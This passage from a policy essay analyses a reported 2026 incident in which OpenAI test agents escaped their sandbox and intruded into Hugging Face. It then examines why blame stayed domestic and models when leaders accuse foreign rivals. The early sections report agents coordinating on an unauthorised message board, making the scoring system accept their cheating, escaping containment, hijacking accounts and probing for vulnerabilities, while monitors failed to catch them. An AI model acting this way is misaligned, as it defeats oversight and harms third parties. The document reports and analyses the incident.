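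Part of the argument was over whether to blame the company or the software. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said that "the AI itself was the attacker". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words like "rogue", because OpenAI had given the models both the task and the tools for it. Saying that a product has "gone rogue" makes its developer sound unlucky rather than careless, even if the developer ran a dangerous test in a poorly secured environment. So a developer doesn't need a foreign scapegoat if the public is willing to blame the AI.

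In Congress, politicians from both parties concentrated on OpenAI. On July 23, Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A Reuters story published by Lieu's office covers the act and a separate bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors. On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a briefing on why the controls had failed and why OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They did not suggest in the letter that any foreign government was involved.

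The White House said less. An official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation after a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure. In August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke of "specific security concerns" about AI while defending the administration's preference for non-regulatory measures, according to CyberScoop (2026).

Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and coordinated efforts over several days to make the test's scoring system accept their cheating. On this account, a foreign instigator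 could have played little part. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI similarly blames flaws in its own training and testing, including training that had rewarded cheating. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and says other developers' models will soon be as capable.

The investigation covered only July 7–13, a period OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. OpenAI's own account traces unauthorised communication between agents to May 12 and unintended internet access to May 26, but its timeline lists nothing involving Hugging Face before July. Three weeks later, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cited researchers who had reviewed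 the activity and found that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for vulnerabilities as early as May. The finding showed that the developer's first full account could be incomplete even after it had admitted responsibility, though it did not change the culprit.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Chinese reports on the intrusion also focused on the agents and GLM-5.2's role, judging by two that EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes.

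### Why the blame stayed at home

After July 21, the evidence made a foreign culprit very unlikely. OpenAI had built the models, reduced their safeguards, run them and ordered the test, although nobody had ordered an attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, an American model had also done most of the work, but Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it. Fox Business' headline, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, names the hackers before the American product. The two cases suggest that the operator's nationality matters more than the developer's when people know, or think they know, who the operator is.

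Schneier wrote that an identical intrusion by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis". Nobody can test that, but it is plausible for the United States, where officials had already drafted measures against Chinese models. Other governments might respond differently. South Korea, for example, reacted quietly to the attacks on its banks.

The absence of deaths probably explains why the government didn't accuse China in the five days before OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face was still running, few people outside the industry had noticed the attack, and hardly anyone was blaming the government, so a leader had little blame to shift. In the model of the leader's choice, suppose that $G$, the gain from accusing China, is only 2, while $E$, the harm from retaliation and lost cooperation, is still 3. The leader then stays silent even if nobody could expose a false charge. So the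 July case doesn't show whether fear of exposure restrains leaders.

Having a single victim with its own evidence also helped. Hugging Face had recorded the attack and could have contradicted a false story. Its business depends on open models, many of them Chinese, so it had a commercial reason to resist a rumour that a Chinese open model had attacked it. If a failure harmed thousands of patients or bank customers instead, they would have no logs and no common spokesperson.

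A wish to keep good relations with Beijing explains much less. In the same week as OpenAI's admission, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), so officials weren't avoiding all offence to China. They might still have hesitated to accuse the Chinese government of a cyberattack, which is a much more serious charge than copying by a Chinese company.

OpenAI discovered its role quickly partly because of luck. The main activity against Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, because agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems. If they had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have remained unaware of its role while the public looked for a culprit. The Record said it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's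 analysis.

OpenAI also had reasons to admit responsibility once it knew. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions and had gone to the police, so someone else might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. By speaking first, OpenAI could describe the intrusion as a failed test before anyone called it a crime. It did not have to disclose much else. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. However, OpenAI's statement that the models were its own was the part that mattered for preventing foreign blame.

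The law might not have required a report of the July intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the events that developers would have to report under the Kill Switch Act, which include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and loss of control, but only when these occur outside structured testing. The intrusion began in a structured test, so the bill would probably have exempted the incident its sponsors cited. California's existing rule for loss of control covers cases of death or injury, and the intrusion caused neither.

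### Three ways to bring a foreign rival into the story

When a domestic system fails, its developer and the officials who oversaw it have several ways of redirecting attention abroad.

| Deflection | What it implies about the domestic system | What could refute it | Used after the July intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A foreign state did it" | The system was not responsible | The developer's logs | Apparently not |
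| "A foreign state sabotaged it" | The system caused the harm because an enemy had tampered with it | A search of training data and access records | Apparently not |
| "Restraint would hand the lead to China" | The system may have caused the harm, but limits on such systems would be worse | Very little, since it concerns the future | Yes |

The sabotage charge would be harder to refute than the claim that China carried out the attack. Sabotage would be technically possible, since someone can poison a model's training data or bribe an employee. Ruling it out would mean searching an enormous body of data, most of which the developer controls, and the developer would benefit if people believed the charge. OpenAI mostly gave up the option of blaming sabotage when it published an explanation based on its own training, but a developer that published nothing could keep that option for years.

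The argument about America's lead shifts attention from who was responsible to what would happen if America slowed down. It isn't foreign blame in the strict sense, because it doesn't claim that China caused any harm. It also carries little risk for the speaker. Beijing has no reason to retaliate against an American president for wanting to stay ahead, and no investigator can disprove a prediction about a race. In the model, $E$ and $r$ are both close to zero, so even a small political gain makes the argument worth using.

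Trump made this argument on July 29, when a reporter asked about controls after the OpenAI incident. *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're looking at controls", but he didn't want limits under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He exaggerated in saying that China had "virtually no controls", since it requires companies to register public chatbots and tests them for forbidden content. He also said he knew many people in the industry and didn't want to restrict them. In the reported remarks, he didn't address whether OpenAI should be held responsible for the intrusion.

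It would be unfair to call the whole answer an evasion. Trump held this view before there was any incident to explain. PBS News (2026) reported on May 21 that he had called off the signing of an AI order because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On July 29 he also left open the possibility of new controls, which Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) treated as the main news. He was also answering a current policy question, since more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had just signed a petition for tools that could give people more time to deal with the risks.

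The argument about the race with China has some force against limits on training or releasing models. OpenAI said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". But the failure in July was in containment and monitoring, and a country can isolate its tests from the internet and still build the best models. A politician who cites the race when asked about a poorly contained test has not answered the question, even if they believe the argument.

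Senators similarly cited competition from China when they argued for clearer rules. In a letter Fortune (2026) reported on in early August, they complained that the federal government treated American models inconsistently and warned that customers might switch to Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, replied that the high prices of American models were a bigger reason to switch. The senators wanted more consistent policy rather than none, so politicians can cite the prospect of losing to China to argue for regulation as well as against it.

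The intrusion could also have led to measures against China without anyone blaming China for it. In SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep said the timing might push American policymakers towards broader restrictions, especially because of concern about Chinese open-weights models. A failure inside a closed American laboratory would then have led to limits on its foreign competitors. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* also described the intrusion as reigniting Washington's fight over open models, although those models had helped the victim.

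### The debate in September

By September the argument was about the dangers of advanced AI in general, and the intrusion was only one of several examples. On September 19 Trump announced that he was creating an "AI Force" and would appoint a czar to run it (Chen, 2026, *Now Trump says he's creating an AI Force*). He wrote, "We will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry, but said the government would look for bad conduct through the existing criminal justice system (Earle, 2026, *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*).

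In the quoted text, Trump blamed a domestic group, the "Radical Left", for fears about AI, and listed those fears with Russia, global warming and his impeachments as "hoaxes". He did not say that China was spreading the fears or would benefit from them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to discuss AI and tariffs with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, the next day, which would have been a reason to leave China out. But Trump may have preferred to attack the Democrats because he was facing them in the midterm elections and they were the ones asking for regulation.

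The language of the race returned in a mild form in October. By then Trump had signed the White House Accord, which contained voluntary safety commitments, and the AI Force had become the "Super Intelligence Force". Its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). So the argument that restraint would hand the lead to China was present throughout the debate, but its clearest use as an answer to the July failure came on July 29. In September, the case against restraint rested mostly on denying that there was a serious danger.

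### If people had died

If the agents had broken into a company that schedules ambulances and 40 people had died, reporters would have asked which officials had accepted OpenAI's assurances about the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration had asked OpenAI in June to hold that model back until the company could give those assurances, and the model later took part in the intrusion. Officials could have replied that the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and that nobody had shown it to them. Either way, $G$ would have been much larger than in July.

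OpenAI would also have found it harder to admit responsibility. Its lawyers might have warned of criminal charges and of lawsuits from 40 families, and Delangue could not have forgiven the company on their behalf. Even an honest developer would not have discovered the truth until July 20, four days after the first public report. By then, the legislators and unnamed officials who usually speak early could have blamed China.

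A leader deciding whether to join them would have to guess whether a developer was about to confess. Return to the model's original numbers, with $G = 10$, $E = 3$, $p = 0.3$ and $L = 30$, and assume that if China is innocent, an American system is responsible. Let $q$ be the chance that its developer admits this promptly. If an admission makes exposure of a false charge 90% likely, and silence leaves it at 10%, then

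$$r = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

The leader waits if $r$ is above 1/3, which requires $q$ to be above about 29%. A credible chance that developers will own up can therefore restrain a leader even when that chance is below 50%. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. The July precedent may have raised $q$ a little, and a large damages award in California might lower it again by giving other developers a reason to keep quiet.

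A company probably couldn't stay silent for long, because employees, cloud companies and victims would all hold pieces of the evidence. Within days of OpenAI's admission, sources told Reuters that the company had failed to notice its agents' attack for a week, and outside researchers later found the activity from May that its timeline had left out. But a leak after three weeks would come too late to prevent an accusation on the second day, and an anonymous source is easier to dismiss than a company's confession.

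This forecast is an inference that assumes an American disaster with dozens of deaths and relations with China much as they were in late 2026. If the developer admitted responsibility within a week, the president would probably not blame China. Some members of Congress would already have done so, and would drop the subject without apologising. The White House would denounce the company, promise controls and warn that excessive restraint would benefit China. If the developer stayed silent, the disaster would at first look like any other cyberattack of unclear origin, and people would be talking about "Chinese hackers" before the end of the week. Once the truth leaked, the accusers would probably ask who had sabotaged the system, because that would let them keep China under suspicion and avoid admitting that they were wrong.

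This forecast would give too much weight to disclosure if the president publicly accused Beijing even after the developer had promptly confessed in detail. It would give disclosure too little weight if the developer stayed silent and its government resisted blaming anyone abroad for a month.

### If someone had stolen the system

A frontier system can also cause harm after its developer loses control of a copy. Suppose a thief steals the parameters of an American company's model, runs them on private hardware and uses them for the attack on the ambulances. The thief may well be foreign, in which case blaming a foreign state could be correct.

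A theft explanation would also be convenient for the developer and for officials. The developer would look like a victim of espionage rather than the cause of 40 deaths, even though it may have failed to protect a dangerous product. Officials could talk about the thief instead of their own supervision. Investigators could confirm the theft only by comparing any recovered copy with the developer's secret original, so they would need help from a company with a strong interest in the answer. They might also find that two parties were involved, such as a state that stole the model and a gang that bought it.

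The public would find a Chinese theft easy to believe because American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation in September, and few people would distinguish that from stealing the parameters. If $p$ rises to 0.7 and the exposure probability is 0.3, the expected loss from accusing is 3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 30 = 5.7. This is well below the gain of 10, so the leader makes the accusation, and about three in ten such accusations are false.

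Blame of foreign actors would probably come fastest in this version, and the developer would join in. Anthropic's 2025 accusation, which the House committee's letter repeated, is a mild precedent. It would count against this prediction if the first congressional hearing after such a theft dealt mainly with the developer's own security.

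## Who would gain from foreign blame, and who would lose?

A president who blames China needs others to repeat the charge, or at least not dispute it. Legislators, companies, security agencies and lawyers would each have their own interests, and so would Beijing. The comparison below is an inference that assumes a disaster in the United States and a Chinese suspect.

| Actor | Foreign open-weights model | Cyberattack of unclear origin | Domestic frontier system |
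|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting government | Gains a culprit, but must explain why it allowed such models | Gains, unless it wants a deal with Beijing | Gains most, if the developer stays silent |
| Opposition | Gains by calling the government soft on China | Gains in the same way | Loses, since weak rules at home are a better target |
| Developer involved | The Chinese developer loses | Gains if a foreign state, not a small gang, beat its safeguards | Gains, unless it was negligent |
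| Its domestic competitors | Closed developers gain customers; open ones may face new rules | Little at stake | Lose a chance to attack a rival, but may avoid new rules |
| Firms using foreign open models | Lose most | Lose if suspicion spreads to their suppliers | Little at stake |
| Security agencies | Gain money and powers | Gain the same, but risk a public mistake | May have to contradict the president |
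| State prosecutors and victims' lawyers | Lose a defendant who can pay | Lose the same | Lose most |
| Advocates of AI regulation | Split over limits on open models | Lose attention | Lose most |
| Accused government | Loses export markets | Loses abroad, but gains an enemy to show its public | Gains once the truth comes out |

### Politicians

A president's interest in blaming China depends on what else the president wants from Beijing. In late 2025 the Trump administration had plenty of grounds to accuse China. Hackers in Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies, had reportedly broken into the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that the administration had nevertheless paused planned sanctions because officials feared losing the trade framework struck with China in October. The administration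 had also not publicly responded to the campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported that the administration shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment for data centres ahead of a leaders' meeting planned for April 2026.

When reporters asked Trump after his May meeting with Xi Jinping whether he had raised cyberattacks, he said that he had, and that Xi "talked about attacks that we did" (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). If both countries carry out cyberattacks, a president has less need to act.

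Two months later, Trump accused China anyway. In his televised *Address to the Nation on Election Security* (2026) on July 16, he announced the release of documents showing that China had acquired information about American voter rolls, most of which is public, and urged Congress to pass a voting bill that lacked the votes in the Senate. Axios' *Trump alleges vast conspiracy to commit and cover up election fraud* (2026) reported that he accused China of interfering in the 2020 election and American intelligence agencies of covering it up. The agencies had concluded that China did not try to influence the outcome.

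Beijing had privately told the administration that future meetings would depend on good relations, according to *Trump's fiery China allegations may threaten superpower truce*, a Reuters story published by Aaj News. But China's foreign ministry only called the claims false and "aimed at vilifying China". RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, noted that the ministry did not demand a retraction or threaten retaliation. In late September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

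The speech concerned an old election and imposed nothing on China, so the cost of retaliation, $E$, in the model of the leader's choice was close to zero. Sanctions over Salt Typhoon, by contrast, would have hurt Chinese organisations. A president who wants a deal may take more care to avoid measures such as sanctions than to avoid harsh words. After dozens of deaths, though, voters might not accept words alone.

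The speech also gives reason to doubt that exposure will deter false accusations. Official findings had already contradicted Trump's claim, and he presented those findings as part of the plot. Supporters who believe that the agencies hide Chinese crimes won't punish a president when the agencies clear China, so the loss from exposure, $L$, may be small.

Opposition politicians can accuse a president of weakness towards China or of lax rules at home. In May 2026, nine Democratic senators called Trump's China policy a failure and urged him not to trade away American security and jobs (Kim, Schumer and colleagues, *Statement on Trump's China Policy Ahead of His Summit with President Xi*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators combined both complaints. According to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, they argued that the administration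 had been sometimes too passive and sometimes too intrusive about AI security, and that China would benefit.

If a Chinese model had attacked the hospitals, Democrats could ask why the administration had shelved its rules on such models. They and the president would both gain from blaming China, and neither side would have much reason to ask how good the evidence was. Citizen Digital's *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* reported in August that pressure for a tougher line was already growing in both parties. Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, had given the administration until January 9, 2026 to answer questions about foreign adversaries' use of autonomous AI for hacking.

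The failure of an American system would divide the parties. The opposition would want to blame weak regulation, and a Chinese culprit would undermine that argument. So the opposition would have a motive to look for flaws in the president's accusation, a motive it would mostly lack in the other two scenarios.

### Companies

An American developer whose system had killed people would have legal reasons to want a foreign culprit. In American negligence law, a criminal's deliberate act can relieve a careless company of liability for the harm, but usually not if the company should have foreseen that kind of crime. In 2003 a federal judge allowed victims of the September 11, 2001 attacks to sue the airlines, their security contractors and Boeing, even though the attackers were known to be foreign terrorists, on the grounds that better passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors might have stopped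 them.

So a developer escapes liability if a foreign state did the damage without using the developer's system, or got past reasonable safeguards, but not if the developer ran a dangerous test with poor containment and a foreign hacker took advantage. Developers that publish reports about foreign hackers misusing their models would find it especially hard to call such an attack unforeseeable.

If a Chinese open-weights model caused the harm, its American competitors would gain most from foreign blame, since some of the model's users would switch to theirs. Dean Ball's view that open-weights models are "ungovernable" may be sincere, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which sells access to closed ones. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips to people who run open models, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called models like Kimi "excellent". After a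 failure like OpenAI's, competitors would be more careful about casting blame. They could win customers by calling OpenAI reckless, but Congress might then write rules for all of them.

Companies that run Chinese models would lose no matter which politicians won the argument. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government in July not to cut off their access, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Being quoted by the ministry could embarrass them after a catastrophe. The Hugging Face case would give them a good practical argument, since Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that under a ban Hugging Face could have used only the American models that had already refused to help. Executives might still prefer to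 replace their Chinese models quietly rather than defend them in public so soon after people had died.

### Agencies, lawyers and campaigners

Security agencies can expect bigger budgets after a foreign attack. In its report on Volt Typhoon, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claims that US agencies invent the threat for this reason (summarised in China Daily, *US passes itself off as victim of cyberattacks to smear China*, 2024). An agency can benefit from a threat it didn't invent, but it does have an incentive to exaggerate.

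American agencies also correct themselves. On August 26, 2026, a Justice Department press release listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the victims of QTFY, the Chinese contractor group whose domains the department had seized. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that the department changed "victims" to "targets" two days later. The FBI's sworn statement, released alongside the original press release, showed that the hackers had compromised only some of the agencies. They failed at NASA because it had already patched its software. The mistake was about the damage, not the culprit, and anyone could spot it by comparing the two documents, whereas an accusation based on secret intelligence would be much harder to check.

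An agency that doubted China's guilt would have less to gain by saying so. After July 2026, its director would know that the president might call such doubts a cover-up.

Victims' lawyers need a defendant who can pay and whom a court can force to hand over documents. Foreign states are usually immune from suit in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out a Maryland resident's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer, because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad. The same reasoning would protect China if its hackers had attacked the hospitals from Shanghai.

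The hospitals might also lose their insurance money. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. After NotPetya, insurers cited war exclusions and refused to pay the drug company Merck, which sued them in the New Jersey courts and won. A hospital's lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to dispute a president's claim that a foreign army was responsible.

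State attorneys general have more choice about whom to blame because they also want votes. Missouri sued China over COVID-19 in 2020, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded it about $24 billion on a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. China took no part in the trial and has not paid. California sued OpenAI, which has money and records within reach of an American court. After an AI catastrophe, an attorney general from the president's party might sue a foreign government, as Missouri did, while one from the other party would probably sue an American company, as California did. Only a suit like California's would be likely to uncover how an American system had failed, and that could take years.

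Foreign blame would mostly hurt advocates of AI regulation, because it draws attention to a system's country of origin instead of its behaviour. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July arguing about whose models people should use, when the important news was what a model had done. Advocates who want limits on publishing powerful models might have a better chance of getting them if a Chinese model had caused the harm, but Congress could restrict only Chinese models.

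The campaigners may also come under suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* alleges that China is trying to hold back American AI by stoking opposition to data centres. People who oppose a data centre usually have reasons of their own, such as electricity prices, but a politician could use the allegation against anyone who asked for stricter rules after a disaster.

### Beijing's reasons to deny, counter-accuse or say nothing

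The Chinese government denies accusations almost automatically. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's Mao Ning rejected the American advisory on distillation without having read the reports about it. Admitting an attack would make the leadership look like an aggressor, and admitting that Chinese criminals had carried it out would make the police look weak. Because Beijing would deny a true charge as quickly as a false one, a denial is almost no evidence of its guilt or innocence.

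Officials may speak more frankly in private than in public. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report about a secret meeting in December 2024, at which Chinese officials linked years of intrusions into American ports and water utilities to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as an admission. Beijing may want Washington to fear such attacks and the Chinese public to believe that China never carries them out.

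Since 2021 China has increasingly responded to accusations by making its own. Weber (2025), in *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*, finds that Beijing still tends to ignore or deny accusations that Germany, Japan or Taiwan make alone, but launches a counter-campaign when they join the United States in making them. The state newspaper Global Times mentioned the NSA only twice in 2021 but linked it to hacking 24 times in 2022, according to KBI.Media's *China's Cyber Revenge*, which adds that the Chinese reports of that period mostly recycled leaked American documents.

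The accusations have since become bolder. According to The Hacker News (2024), a Chinese report in October 2024 dismissed Volt Typhoon as a "political farce" staged by Washington and said the American base in Guam was an attacker rather than a victim. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) wrote that Washington blamed "foreign attackers" to divert attention from its own surveillance system. This tactic would be just as useful to leaders in Beijing.

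Some of China's accusations may be true. American agencies do spy on China, as Trump acknowledged in May. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) responded in March to reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses. If a Chinese grid then failed and investigators found an American AI agent in it, Beijing would have fair grounds to suspect the US government, even if the agent belonged to a criminal.

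Within China, blaming the United States also helps the Ministry of State Security justify its powers and helps Chinese companies sell their products. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quotes the security company 360 on North American hackers and then on how the company uses AI to find them. The newsletter ChinaTalk observes that Chinese media "knows that nationalism sells", and so may produce patriotic stories without instructions.

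After the Hugging Face intrusion, Chinese commentators could promote a Chinese product without accusing anyone of attacking China. Hugging Face's staff had contained the intrusion before they used Z.ai's model to study it, as EconoTimes noted, but Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". State-led accounts spread hashtags about OpenAI losing control. Wei (2026), a former state television correspondent, called the model an "unlikely rescuer" in the commentary *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. A Hugging Face manager also exaggerated the model's role, telling CNBC that it had helped contain the intrusion. But Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of 360, said the main lesson was not that Chinese models beat American ones.

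Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, criticized Anthropic in late August, although the agents were OpenAI's. According to ChinaTalk, the channel argued that Anthropic presents commercial competition as a safety issue, and that China and the United States need a definition of a safety threat that both can accept. If Beijing agrees, it may dismiss an American safety investigation as an attempt to harm Chinese companies.

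Beijing's caution is clearest in a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and warned of danger to China's critical infrastructure. He did not say that anyone had used either model against China. He listed six risks, starting with the political risk that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation.

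A government with that fear has reason to keep quiet about a disaster, especially because accusing the Americans would reveal that its own defences had failed. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing data from the phones of staff at the national time centre in 2022, and of using 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against its networks. The ministry said damage to the centre could have affected finance and power supplies, Fortune reported. Announcing an attack three years later, with no disaster to explain, was safer than announcing one during a blackout.

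If a disaster were too large to hide, Chen's article would serve Beijing much as the House chairs' report would serve Washington, because it already names suspects. The evidence might be just as ambiguous. Days before the article appeared, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product. If an American model were found in a Chinese power station, either the Pentagon or students could be responsible. Anthropic might have logs that could settle the question, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them or make their contents public.

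### How accusations close off evidence

In the hospital case, suppose the attacker rented a server from a company in Shenzhen, so only the Chinese authorities could force the company to hand over its records. Washington accuses Beijing on the second day. Beijing denies it and asks for proof, but the American agencies won't publish their best evidence, to protect their sources.

Beijing then makes its own accusation. The day after the Justice Department named QTFY, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian brought up the attack on the time centre and complained that Washington had never responded to it. Feng's Global Times article added an unnamed expert's claims about two more hacking groups operating from the United States. By then, each government wants the other to explain itself first, and an official who offers help looks weak.

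Each side also stops believing the other's evidence. Weber describes an April 2024 report in which China's virus response centre misrepresented research by two security companies to argue that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang. If a criminal gang really had attacked the hospitals, Beijing would have to make the same argument again, and few people in Washington would believe it.

Engineers and scientists could sometimes bypass their governments, but at some risk. China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026) reported that three days after the distillation advisory, China's commerce ministry threatened measures under the Counter-Espionage Law against American espionage. An employee in Shenzhen would hesitate to send server logs to the FBI, and an American developer that sent its logs to Beijing could expect Congress to summon it.

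Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers already have fewer chances to meet, and need to be able to talk without fearing that it could affect their future travel. Companies are withdrawing too. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor.

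Meanwhile the hosting company may delete its logs on schedule. Nobody needs to destroy evidence deliberately if the two governments argue for long enough.

An accusation also makes the other side's behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators think there is a 30% chance that the Chinese state is responsible. A guilty government would refuse to share the records 95% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse a quiet request 30% of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance of guilt to 58%. After a public accusation, an innocent government might refuse 80% of the time, because agreeing would look like submission, and a refusal would raise the chance only to 34%. Investigators therefore learn more by asking before anyone makes an accusation, though the public would probably take a refusal as a confession in either case.

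The lost records also make further accusations safer. With the model's original numbers, if losing the records cut the exposure probability $r$ from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected loss from accusing would fall from 13.5 to 7.2, which is less than the gain of 10. Retaliation that has already begun also can't deter the next accuser.

The two governments can still talk about other things while this goes on. They agreed to set up the AI safety channel in September, after the election speech, the QTFY seizures and the distillation advisory, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But nobody had died in those disputes, and none required one government to open its records to the other within days.

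### Ranked predictions

These predictions are inferences, listed in order of confidence. All but the last assume dozens of deaths in the United States, an unidentified attacker, and relations with China much as they were in late 2026.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing denies responsibility within two days of a formal American accusation | 95% | Two days of silence, or an admission |
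| Victims or a state prosecutor sue an American company within six months, even if Washington blames China | 90% | Six months without such a suit |
| Chinese officials or state media answer a formal accusation with claims of American hacking within a week | 85% | A week of denials alone |
| Leading opposition politicians call the president weak on China within two weeks, if a Chinese model or Chinese-speaking operators are involved | 80% | They mainly ask for better evidence, or support the president |
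| If the model was Chinese, American companies that use such models lobby against an immediate ban within a month | 75% | No company or trade association objects publicly |
| If a meeting with Xi is due within two months, the president blames China but imposes no sanctions on Chinese state bodies in the first month | 60% | Such sanctions, or a month in which the president doesn't blame China |
| After a comparable disaster in China, officials do not name an American model or agency as the culprit in the first week | 60% | A ministry or state media names one within the week |

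The prediction about sanctions is weak because it rests on Salt Typhoon and the election speech, and neither followed a mass killing. The prediction about China could fail if the disaster struck a large city, because the government could not hide it and would have to explain it by the next morning.

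## What do past investigations of disputed disasters show?

Governments have investigated disputed disasters under very different rules. Air crash investigators follow a procedure that countries agreed on decades ago, whereas the scientists who went to Wuhan in 2021 worked on terms that China helped to write after the outbreak. Five features of an inquiry matter most to a leader who is tempted to blame a rival, and they can be included in the model of the leader's choice.

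If the inquiry's mandate existed before the disaster, the leader can announce it on the first evening, which lowers $G$, the gain from accusing. The choice of members affects $L$, the accuser's loss from exposure, because supporters can shrug off a finding by people they distrust. The exposure probability $r$ depends on what access the investigators can compel, when they must publish and who can stop them. An inquiry exposes a false charge only if it survives, gets the evidence and publishes while the accuser still has to answer for the charge. If $s$, $a$ and $t$ are the chances of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, then

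$$r = s \times a \times t$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, $r$ is 0.19. That is below the threshold of 1/3 in the original example, so the leader accuses. A firm deadline that raised $t$ to 0.9 would raise $r$ to 0.43, and the leader would wait. But even investigators with perfect access and a firm deadline deter nobody if a government can easily shut them down. (Journalists and leakers can also expose a false charge, so the formula understates $r$.)

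| Disaster investigated | Mandate in advance? | Members | Access they could compel | Deadline | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, Iran, 2020 | Yes | Iranian investigators, with foreign representatives | Only what Iran allowed | 30 days, then 12 months if possible | Iran |
| Flight 17, Ukraine, 2014 (safety inquiry) | Yes | Dutch investigators, with foreign representatives | Little in separatist territory or Russia | The same | The Netherlands |
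| Chemical attacks in Syria, 2014–17 | For the later attacks | UN and chemical weapons experts | Little in practice, despite a UN order to cooperate | 90 days for the first report | Any permanent member of the Security Council, at renewal |
| COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan | No | 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts | None | None | China |
| Nord Stream explosions, 2022 | No joint mandate | Danish, Swedish and German authorities, separately | Evidence in their own countries | None | Each country, but only its own inquiry |
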